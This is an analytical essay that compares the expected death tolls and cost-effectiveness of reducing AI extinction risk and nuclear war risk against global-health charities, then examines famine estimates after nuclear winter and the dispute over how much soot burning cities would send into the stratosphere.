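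By September 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people, against 8% for a biological one. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament thought an AI catastrophe much less likely to kill nearly everyone. The median expert there gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2% and 0.4%. Extinction therefore makes up a quarter of the experts' figure and a fifth of the superforecasters'. The power law for war deaths also predicts a quarter when used with the right exponent. That may be a coincidence, but the forecasts suggest that many informed people expect AI disasters to vary in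 size.

Anyone who cites the historical record to argue that an AI catastrophe is unlikely also has to apply it to nuclear war. A war that killed 5 billion people would kill about 60% of humanity, and the worst year in Grilo's six centuries of data killed 1%. Grilo is consistent about this. His *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war* estimates a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war before 2050 and an average of 392 million deaths from climate-driven famine if one occurs. That makes 12.9 million expected deaths, not counting those killed by the explosions. For AI, he fitted a power law to forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes and got a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 330,000 expected deaths. On these estimates, nuclear war causes about 40 times as many expected deaths as AI, but its toll is less than 1% of the 2 billion that Lifland's inputs imply.

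Michael replied that someone 99% confident in Grilo's model should still get most of their estimate of extinction risk from the other 1%. For example, giving Michael's own estimate of 6% a weight of 1% yields a 0.06% chance of extinction, 15 times Grilo's estimate. At a weight of 2.6%, AI's expected deaths over the next ten years alone would match the 12.9 million that Grilo estimates for nuclear famine.

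## The view that neither risk comes first for people alive today

As Lifland's table showed, the danger with the most expected deaths isn't always the best one to spend money on. What matters is how many deaths each dollar prevents:

deaths averted per dollar = expected deaths × share of the risk removed ÷ cost

On his figures, work on AI and work on nuclear war are both more cost-effective than bed nets. Others have made similar estimates and concluded that a donor who cares only about the living should probably fund neither, because health programs save lives for less money.

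### Lewis's estimate

In 2018 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of human extinction from any cause. He gave no weight to people not yet born. The world then had 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he calculated that the average person would lose 32.5 years in an extinction, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

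Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. He adapted the second assumption from work on biological risk by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

A one-in-a-million cut in risk, multiplied by 247 billion life-years, saves 247,000 life-years at about $4,000 each. Lewis's own total was 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. His average cut in risk was 1.3 in a million, probably because he used ranges rather than single values for his inputs.

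Yet Lewis reported a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is so much higher because it averages the cost per life-year across simulations, and that cost is very high when the money saves few life-years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 billion is equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 life-years. On average it saves 330,000, or one for every $3,000. But the cost per life-year is $16,700 in the first case and $1,700 in the second, which averages to $9,200. A donor who wants to save as many expected life-years as possible should use the $3,000 figure, so Lewis's headline figure makes the work look about three times as expensive as his model implies.

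Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is cost-effective for people who care only about the living, but probably not the most cost-effective option. He added that we should be suspicious if it turned out to be the best. Rich countries pay far more than $9,200 for a year of life. Britain's health service uses a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year, and American researchers often cite $50,000, though Shulman and Thornley regard both figures as out of date and too low.

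He thought his inputs were somewhat conservative. If the risk were ten times higher, or if spending reduced it ten times as effectively, each life-year would cost a tenth as much. In the discussion that followed, one reader described an earlier model that gave a cost of about £2 per healthy year of life. The reader admitted that the answer should have been at least ten to a hundred times higher, and that the cost of reducing the risk was "just pulled from the air".

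### The global-health benchmark

The usual standard for comparison is GiveWell (2021), a nonprofit that searches for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. It estimates that for grants made from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost an average of $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through incentives for vaccination and $5,500 through malaria nets (figures last updated in November 2025). At Lewis's figure of $3,000 per life-year, saving an average person from extinction costs nearly $100,000, about 20 times as much.

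The gap is wider when measured in years of life, because these charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead than the average person. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets a minimum standard of one healthy year of life per $100 for health grants. That $100 is about one-thirtieth of Lewis's $3,000.

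These comparisons depend heavily on Lewis's 1% risk per century. If $1 billion achieves what he assumed, work on extinction risk reaches the $100 standard once the risk is about 0.4% a year, or 4% over a decade. On the same assumption, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% within ten years should expect AI work to beat malaria nets. Grilo's estimate of 0.004% by 2100 leads to the opposite conclusion.

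The health figures also rest on much better evidence. In one large randomized trial, giving children the antibiotic azithromycin reduced child deaths by about 14%. Nobody can run such a trial for extinction risk. Even so, GiveWell considers its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally, so a cautious donor might reasonably discount a guess about extinction much more heavily. When many options have very uncertain estimates, the one that looks best often does so partly because its value was overestimated.

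### Diminishing returns and the growth of AI safety

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted a higher estimate of the risk than Lewis did but still doubted that donors who care only about the living should fund work on existential risk. He reasoned that the first money spent on a problem achieves the most per dollar.

Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would prevent 82 million expected deaths among people alive today. Health charities could save that many people for $369 billion, at $4,500 each, so work on extinction risk saves present lives more cheaply if it removes a percentage point for less than that. Todd, using older figures, put the threshold at $234 billion. He thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion but the next might cost $100 billion or more, and that donors and governments would spend at least tens of billions over the coming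 decades whatever any one person did. A new donation would add to the end of that spending, where he guessed it would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. He concluded that there was a good chance GiveWell's charities would save present lives more cheaply.

Lifland was less sure that the first billion dollars spent on AI risk would achieve much. The field had no settled methods, so there might be no easy progress for early money to buy, and he wasn't certain that past work, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm. Todd accepted this point, but his best guess was that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. An extra dollar then does half as much good once spending has doubled.

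Spending has grown a lot since that exchange in 2022. Todd had put spending on the top priorities in existential risk at under $300 million a year. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is somewhat inflated, because $1 billion of it is Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks and some grants appear twice, but it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).

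If returns are logarithmic in yearly spending, an extra dollar does about a sixth as much good at $1.85 billion a year as it did at $300 million. Another participant in the 2022 discussion thought AI safety would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities only for roughly the first $3 billion. Spending for 2025 and 2026 alone comes to $2.4 billion.

AI safety may receive much more money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy, according to the technology news site TNW. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release $37 billion. If a twentieth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, it would double the 2026 total.

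But the same wealth is also making lives more expensive to save through health charities. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved its standard from a healthy year of life per $50 to one per $100, mainly because it expects more money from its main funder and others. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a similar but smaller change. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. It now accepts programs that do 6 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, down from 8.

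The growth in spending therefore strengthens Todd's argument, but by less than the AI figures alone suggest. It does little to settle Lifland's doubt, because a larger budget isn't evidence of a smaller risk. At $1.85 billion a year, ten years of AI safety work would cost $18.5 billion and would match GiveWell's charities on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction seems small if the risk is several percent. However, a donor today is paying for the last part of the reduction, which probably costs more per point than the average.

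### Why governments might still spend far more

Todd agreed with Shulman that the United States government should spend more on these risks, even if it cared only about its own citizens. This is consistent with his advice to donors, because governments will pay far more to save a life than donors need to. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million, more than 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save someone. A program can therefore be an excellent choice for a government that would otherwise pay for safer roads, even if donors would save more lives by buying malaria nets.

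Shulman and Thornley use this standard to argue for a ten-year program against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assume it would cost $400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans.

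Shulman and Thornley then value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the department's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and the benefits only after ten years, and discount the benefits at 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today, which is still more than the cost. They actually expect a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, and with the department's main value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

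The weakest input is the estimate that the program would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the number easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

Their program would still be an expensive way to save lives by a donor's standard. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000, more than three times GiveWell's $4,500 per life. These estimates leave out smaller disasters that the program would prevent, and they use the full $400 billion even though the listed items add up to $320 billion.

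Nearly all of that money is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for nuclear risk, for measures such as taking American missiles off high alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. They allow another $10 billion for research and policy work on AI safety. They don't estimate how much either part would reduce its risk, so we can't tell from their total which deserves more. But on the same conservative assumptions, spending $10 billion on either would be worth the cost to the government if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would need about a 1 in 2,250 chance to match GiveWell's charities.

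The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks the government's question about AI alone. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period and can reduce it by giving up some consumption during the period. They care only about their own lives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

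Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180 years. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model starts with a 1% risk over ten years and assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending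 did little to reduce it.

These shares look far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count only one year of spending against the value of a whole remaining life, although the spending lasts ten years. If we count all ten, the best amount to spend under Jones's main assumptions is nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best share would be about 8% of GDP a year.

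The same correction lowers the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion. That is still 30 times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", which could well be true even though his model overstates the amount.

It depends on how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. On Jones's very pessimistic main assumptions, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes only a quarter of the risk. Lewis assumes that $10 billion over a decade removes a hundredth of the risk, about 90 times as much as the first $10 billion removes in Jones's model. If the risk is 1%, that spending would save 33,000 expected American lives at about $300,000 each, which is cheap by the government's standard.

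### What experts think would reduce nuclear risk

For nuclear war, at least, some experts have estimated how much particular policies would help. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest expert survey, asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters how six policies would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. The median expert thought that all six together would halve it, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

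Both groups expected the most from a crisis communications network, a secure system that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk directly, in pairs or as a group. The median expert thought it would reduce the risk by a quarter. Supporters cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as proof that leaders need to communicate quickly. Skeptics replied that some governments haven't answered the hotlines they already have, and that a better line wouldn't remove the causes of conflict.

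Williams and colleagues also asked what would happen if a nonprofit received $500 million to get each policy adopted. The median expert thought this would raise the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster thought it would raise the chance from 10% to 18%.

These answers give a rough estimate of the cost of saving a life. The median expert thought the network would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, so a 10-point increase in the chance of getting the network would lower the risk by 0.085 points. If the average catastrophe killed 100 million people, that would save 85,000 lives in expectation, at about $5,900 each. The median superforecaster expected the network to lower the risk by only 0.1 points, so an 8-point increase in its chance of adoption would lower the risk by 0.008 points.

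| Average deaths in a nuclear catastrophe | Cost per expected life saved, experts' medians | Cost per expected life saved, superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $59,000 | $625,000 |
| 100 million | $5,900 | $62,500 |
| 1 billion | $590 | $6,250 |

On the experts' figures, the network costs about as much per life saved as malaria nets if the average catastrophe kills around 100 million people, and far less if it kills a billion. This seriously challenges the view that health charities come first. It also suggests that Lifland's estimate of $25 billion to remove 1% of the nuclear risk was much too pessimistic. If a policy would cut the risk by a quarter, making it 10 percentage points more likely removes 2.5% of the risk, at a cost of $200 million for each 1%. The superforecasters' answers imply about $400 million for each 1%.

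There are good reasons not to rely on these prices. They come from multiplying the median answers to separate questions, and the result need not match what any one person believes. When Williams and colleagues calculated each expert's estimate of how much the money would help, the median was a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of adoption, which would raise it from 15% to only 21%. That change alone raises the experts' cost at 100 million deaths to about $9,800. The experts also disagreed about the network's effect, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a more than 200-fold difference.

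The $500 million pays for persuading governments, which would still have to pay for the network itself. Respondents judged the network's effect as if work began at once, but judged the chance of adoption with three more years allowed, which would leave less time before 2045. The $500 million would also be a single grant for one of the most promising policies, so a second or third grant would probably achieve less.

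The calculation also assumes that a better line between leaders would prevent the deadliest wars as often as smaller ones. If it mostly stopped limited exchanges, the average toll would be too high a figure to use. That toll affects the result more than anything else in the table except the choice between experts' and superforecasters' figures. On the superforecasters' figures, the network saves lives for less than GiveWell's $4,500 each only if the average catastrophe kills more than about 1.4 billion people, and a nuclear war could probably kill that many only by causing a global famine.

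## How studies arrive at billions of famine deaths after a nuclear war

The explosions in a nuclear war would probably kill hundreds of millions of people at most. Estimates in the billions also count deaths from the famine that might follow. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models a war in which 4,400 nuclear weapons hit cities in seven countries. In the model, the weapons kill 360 million people directly, and about five billion more starve within two years, most of them outside the countries attacked.

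Direct deaths come to about 5% of humanity, and famine raises the total to about 80%. If the chance of a full-scale war this century is 5%, as Ord estimates, AI would cause as many expected deaths as nuclear war if its probability of killing everyone were about 0.3% without counting the famine, or 4% counting it.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, which can merge into a firestorm that drives soot high into the air. If the soot stays in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which ends about 12 km up, rain washes it out within days. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above, stays for years because no rain falls there and little air passes between the two layers.

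Sunlight helps lift the soot because soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* presents animations of climate simulations in which soot climbs well into the stratosphere within a week and winds then spread it over both hemispheres. Volcanic particles fall out much sooner because sunlight does not lift them this way.

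Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 did undergo this lifting. It rose into the stratosphere, circled the world and stayed for many months, which gives Xia and colleagues more confidence in their simulations. But those fires sent up at most about 0.02 teragrams (Tg) of soot (1 Tg is a million metric tons). The smallest war in the study sends up 5 Tg, about 250 times as much. The fires are therefore weak evidence of how much soot burning cities would send up, which researchers dispute.

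The result is nuclear winter, a global cooling and darkening that lasts for years. The average temperature over the world's farmland falls by as much as 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and as much as 14.8°C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler than now during the last Ice Age. The cold is worst within one or two years of the war and lasts more than ten. Cooling also weakens the summer monsoons, so less rain falls on the regions that depend on them.

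Crops grow more slowly in the cold and may not ripen before the season ends. The losses are largest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where the growing season is already short. A war in South Asia could therefore damage harvests more in China and Russia than in India.

### The six wars

Xia and colleagues used six scenarios for week-long wars from earlier research, five between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies. A weapon's yield is its explosive energy, measured in kilotons (kt) of TNT. The 15 kt weapons in the smaller wars have about the same yield as the Hiroshima bomb.

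| War | Soot | Weapons on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of Year 2 | Famine's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 90% |
| India–Pakistan | 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 95% |
| India–Pakistan | 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1,426 million | 94% |
| India–Pakistan | 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2,081 million | 94% |
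| India–Pakistan | 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2,512 million | 94% |
| United States–Russia | 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5,341 million | 94% |

Every one of these wars kills more than 10 million people, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe, before anyone starves. Famine then causes at least nine-tenths of the total deaths.

The amount of soot is an assumption in these calculations. The climate simulations start with the soot already in the stratosphere and calculate its effect on the weather, so they can't show whether the cities would produce that much.

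### From soot to calories

The estimate uses three linked computer models. A climate model calculates temperature, rain and sunlight around the world for 15 years after the war. A crop model uses that weather to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A third model calculates how much fish people could catch at sea.

In the smallest war, the four crops provide 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years, which would be the largest shortfall since United Nations records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50% in the 47 Tg war and about 90% in the largest, three to four years after the fighting. Fish decline less than crops, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories, so even a much bigger catch would feed few people.

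The four crops and the fish supply almost half of what people eat. For other plants, such as vegetables and potatoes, Xia and colleagues assumed that each country's harvest would fall by the same percentage as its harvest of the four crops. They calculated the supply of meat, milk and eggs from the loss of grass and animal feed.

People could eat some of the grain that they now give to animals. After the eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815, farmers in New England sold livestock that they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously refused. The study therefore includes three possible responses:

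- Farmers go on raising animals as before.
- People eat half of the animals' grain, and farmers use the other half to keep a smaller number of animals.
- Farmers stop raising animals after the first year. People eat half of the grain, and the rest goes to waste.

The table uses the second response, which gives the fewest deaths. The choice of response matters most in the smallest war, where the number of people without food ranges from 255 million to 409 million. In the largest war, it ranges only from 5.34 billion to 5.44 billion, because hardly any grain grows for people or animals.

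### From calories to deaths

To estimate each country's food supply from the harvests, the studies also assume that people eat all the stored food in the first year and that international food trade stops because exporters keep what they have. Each country must then live in Year 2 on what it grows.

That food goes to as many people as it can support at 1,911 calories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep up normal physical activity. Everyone else receives nothing and counts as dead by the end of the year. For a country whose food comes to less than 1,911 calories per person,

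share without food = 1 − (calories per person ÷ 1,911)

If the food comes to more than that, nobody in the country starves.

India is a good example in the largest war because none of the 4,400 weapons falls there. It had 1,206 million people in 2010, the year the population and food data come from. The study's results for India imply that it has about 2,200 calories per person per day before the war. The war reduces this by 65%, to about 770 calories. That is 40% of 1,911 calories, so India can feed about 485 million people, and the other 720 million get no food.

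Sharing the food equally would be even worse. The average person burns about 1,145 calories a day at rest, so on 770 calories everyone would lose weight quickly and eventually die. But a smaller ration for the people who do eat would save some lives. At 1,500 calories each, which might be enough for people who did little physical work, India could feed about 620 million people.

In the same calculation, deaths begin only once a country has lost its surplus food, and they rise with each further loss. This is why India escapes famine in most of the smaller wars. In the 37 Tg war it loses 4.7% of its food, leaving about 2,100 calories per person a day, and nobody starves. In the 47 Tg war it loses 17.8%, leaving about 1,800 calories, and 66 million people starve.

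### Where the two billion and the five billion die

In the headline results, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first figure applies only to the two largest of the five India–Pakistan wars modeled. The smallest leaves about a tenth as many people without food as the largest.

In the 37 Tg war, none of the 2 billion people without food are in India or Pakistan, though the calculation excludes the damage that the weapons would do to roads, farms and supply chains. China has 991 million people without food, nearly half of the total, and Russia, Japan and the United States have more than 100 million each. China's harvest falls by 77%, and India's by only 6%.

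In the largest war, the seven attacked countries are the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. About 2.1 billion of the people without food live in those countries, and the other 3.2 billion elsewhere. Australia can still feed its whole population, because wheat supplies nearly half of its calories once trade stops and grows about as well there in the cooler climate as it does now. Xia and colleagues expect that refugees would go to Australia, but their calculation doesn't include them.

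The largest war would kill about 5.3 billion people, 5 billion of them through famine. Adding direct deaths to famine deaths gives 5.7 billion, but that counts many people twice, because the famine calculation starts from the whole population and doesn't remove people the explosions have already killed. The seven attacked countries would have food for only 19 million of their 2.16 billion people, so nearly everyone killed by the weapons would otherwise have starved. The India–Pakistan wars involve much less double-counting because the direct deaths and the hunger are mostly in different countries.

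Deaths rise much more slowly than the number of weapons. Using 4,400 weapons of 100 kt instead of 250 is about an 18-fold increase, but it leaves only 2.6 times as many people without food. A war with 500 such weapons leaves nearly half as many people without food as the full-scale war does. A regional war of that size would add as many expected famine deaths as a full-scale war if it were a little more than twice as likely.

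These figures are for the 6.7 billion people in the 2010 data, so shares are better for estimating deaths among people alive now. The share without food is 4% in the smallest war, or about 310 million of today's 8.2 billion people. It is 31% to 37% in the two largest wars between India and Pakistan, or about 2.5 to 3.1 billion people, and 80% in the war between the United States and Russia, or about 6.5 billion. This scaling assumes that food production has grown as fast as the population since 2010, with similar shares in each country.

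### What the numbers mean

The tolls count people whom the remaining food could not support if governments and farmers behaved as the study assumes. They are not predictions of what people would do. Xia and colleagues write in their abstract that more than 5 billion people "could die", but "would die" appears in the headings of their supplementary tables and in the press release from Rutgers University, where Xia and Robock work.

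The study does not support Robock's stronger claim in the release that a nuclear war of any size would kill billions of people by destroying the world's food systems. In the smallest war it models, 255 million people would be left without food if trade stopped, and about 4 million if trade continued.

By the study's rule, stopping trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, or roughly 350 million, without food even in a normal year with no war. That is more than in the smallest war, because only the war figure assumes that people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. In the largest war, continuing trade would lower the toll only from 5.34 to 5.32 billion.

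The middle of the range depends more on how people share food. If the world shared all its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even in the 47 Tg war. The 2.5 billion deaths estimated for that war therefore result from unequal distribution and from feeding grain to livestock, as well as from the lost harvest. Equal sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war, since between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished even in 2020, when farms produced more than enough for everyone.

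Within each country, however, the study's distribution of food is unrealistically efficient. Nobody eats more than the ration while others starve, and no food goes to people who will die anyway. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher who reviewed the paper for the journal, told Scientific American (*Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*) that the study was a useful step. But he noted that it relied on national production figures, while different regions of a country grow different crops for different purposes.

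The death toll would be higher if the calculation included fuel and fertilizer shortages, radioactive contamination of farmland and killing frosts. The calculation also stops at the end of Year 2, although the harvest in the largest war is worse in the third and fourth years. In Year 2, the four main crops and sea fish provide 82% fewer calories than normal. The loss from crops later reaches about 90%, and that harvest could feed only a little over half as many people as the Year 2 supply.

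The estimate also leaves out measures that would lower the death toll, such as switching to hardier crops, farming warmer land, building greenhouses and producing food that needs little sunlight. Critics think such measures could save a great many people.

For every war above 5 Tg, the study relies on one climate simulation, one crop model and one fishery model. At 5 Tg, the crop model could be compared with six others and predicted smaller losses than their average, so it doesn't seem to exaggerate the effect of a small cooling. But most crop models are designed for present or warmer climates, and a sudden drop of nearly 15°C is far outside those conditions. According to Robock's site, Cheryl Harrison and other members of the group published their model output in a more accessible form in 2026, which should make independent checks easier.

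### Ultraviolet radiation and later crop studies

Soot in the stratosphere also damages the ozone layer, which normally absorbs about 90% of UV-B, the more harmful ultraviolet radiation. The soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. Ozone loss lets more UV-B reach the ground, but the soot offsets some of this by blocking sunlight, including ultraviolet.

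*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resulting skin cancer deaths. After a 5 Tg war, ozone loss raises UV-B at the surface more than the soot lowers it. UV-B peaks about 20% above normal in one set of simulations and up to 55% above normal in a newer set with updated chemistry. The older set gives 5,300 extra skin cancer deaths in 15 years, and the newer one gives 9,800 in 10 years. A few years of exposure raise a person's risk for life, so deaths continue long after the ozone recovers. The newer set gives about 75,000 extra deaths over a century.

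A 150 Tg war has the opposite effect at first. The soot cuts UV-B at the ground by about 90% within six months. UV-B rises above normal only after about six years, and is about 40% above normal by years 8 and 9. Over 15 years, skin cancer kills 8,500 fewer people than it would have without the war.

These estimates use the population of 2000 and don't subtract the people the war or famine would kill. When Xu and colleagues allowed for famine after the 150 Tg war, the largest reduction in skin cancer deaths over the century fell from 17,000 to 1,100, because most of the people spared from cancer would already have starved. Even 75,000 deaths are 0.03% of the 255 million people without food in the 5 Tg war, so skin cancer makes no practical difference to the comparison with AI.

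Ultraviolet radiation could matter more through its effect on crops, which the 2022 study left out. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) included this effect and simulated maize with a different crop model. In its simulations, yearly production could fall by 7% after a 5 Tg war and by 80% after a 150 Tg war, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. UV-B could lower production by up to a further 7%. That damage peaks six to eight years after the war, so it would slow the recovery but hardly change the number of people who starve by the end of Year 2.

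A second crop model produced similar losses, which makes the harvest estimates somewhat more credible. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because Xia and Charles Bardeen, who ran the climate simulations for the 2022 paper, co-wrote both. A mistake in the amount of soot or in the climate response could affect both results in the same way.

Shi and colleagues also found that farmers could grow about 10% more maize over the recovery period if they planted faster-maturing varieties in the colder years and returned to slower ones as the climate warmed than if they changed nothing. Local seed might not help much, however. In *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that most of the locally adapted traditional cereal varieties they studied would face conditions outside their usual climate range.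 Farmers would need seed from colder regions, and Shi and colleagues warn that there may not be enough of it.

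## Whether the soot would rise and whether people could still be fed

Xia and colleagues' estimates of famine deaths start with soot already in the stratosphere and assume that people do little to replace the lost food. Researchers dispute both assumptions. The expected number of famine deaths can differ nearly seventyfold depending on the soot assumption alone.

### Two simulations of the same war

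Both sides of the soot dispute have modeled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kt over each other's cities. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock and colleagues (2007) argued that modern cities hold a lot of fuel and that sunlight would lift the smoke high into the stratosphere, where it would cool the world for years. This group, which includes Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, assumed that the fires would give off 6.25 Tg of soot and that rain would remove a fifth of it on the way up, leaving 5 Tg, the amount in the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modeled.

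Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, simulated the fires instead of assuming what they would produce in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires gave off about 3.7 Tg of soot, but only 0.2 Tg, or 6%, was above 12 km when the fire simulation ended after 40 minutes. The team then put the soot into a climate model, where rain removed most of it and about 0.8 Tg stayed up long enough to affect the climate for years. They concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

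When Reisner and colleagues started the climate model with the soot distributed as Robock's colleagues had assumed, 3.4 Tg stayed up, so the model doesn't explain the difference. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

| | Robock, Toon and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
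|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square centimeter | 35 g in Indian cities, 25 g in Pakistani cities | About 1 g at first, then 5 g and 73 g in later runs |
| Fires | Firestorms lasting hours | No firestorm at first, firestorms in later runs, all simulated for 40 minutes |
| Share of soot reaching the stratosphere | 70–80% | About 6% in 40 minutes, about 20% in the end |

### Objections and replies

Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) responds one by one to four objections Robock had published. The first was that the simulated fires had too little fuel, because Reisner and colleagues had modeled a suburb of Atlanta rather than a dense South Asian city. A firestorm needs about 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter, and the suburb had about 1.

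In response, they ran two more fires, with 5 and 73 grams. Both were firestorms, and the air in the larger one moved at nearly 180 meters per second, but only 5–6% of the soot was above 12 km after 40 minutes, about the same share as before. The larger fire had 14 times as much fuel as the smaller one but produced only 2.8 times as much soot, which fits their view that such a fire soon runs short of oxygen.

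This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the 73-gram fire still put 1.5 Tg of soot above 12 km. In the first study, the amount in the stratosphere later grew 3.4-fold, and the same growth here would give about 5 Tg, which is Robock's figure. No city in Toon's estimates has as much fuel as the 73-gram fire, though Chinese cities come closest with 50 grams. Reisner and colleagues' estimate stays low mainly because they say their simulations overstate the soot from each kilogram of fuel by a factor of 10 to 100.

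Grilo tried to compare the two groups at the same fuel load, about 22 grams. On Toon's assumptions, the 100 bombs would produce about 4.6 Tg of soot, and 70% of it, or 3.2 Tg, would reach the stratosphere. On Reisner's assumptions, after a correction for the overstated soot, they would produce 0.22 Tg, and 21% of it, or 0.05 Tg, would reach the stratosphere. The amounts reaching the stratosphere differ 68-fold, mostly because the fires make about 20 times as much soot on Toon's assumptions. The share that rises is only a little more than three times as large.

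Robock also objected to the simulation's wind, which can tilt and disperse a smoke plume. Reisner and colleagues replied that their surface wind of 2.4 meters per second was slow enough for a firestorm. Robock objected to the 40-minute limit too, because the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. Reisner and colleagues think the first half hour matters most, because thin, quick-burning materials drive the plume and heavy timbers smolder afterward without lifting much soot. But their simulated suburban fire had given off a third more soot by 40 minutes than by 20, so it had not burned out.

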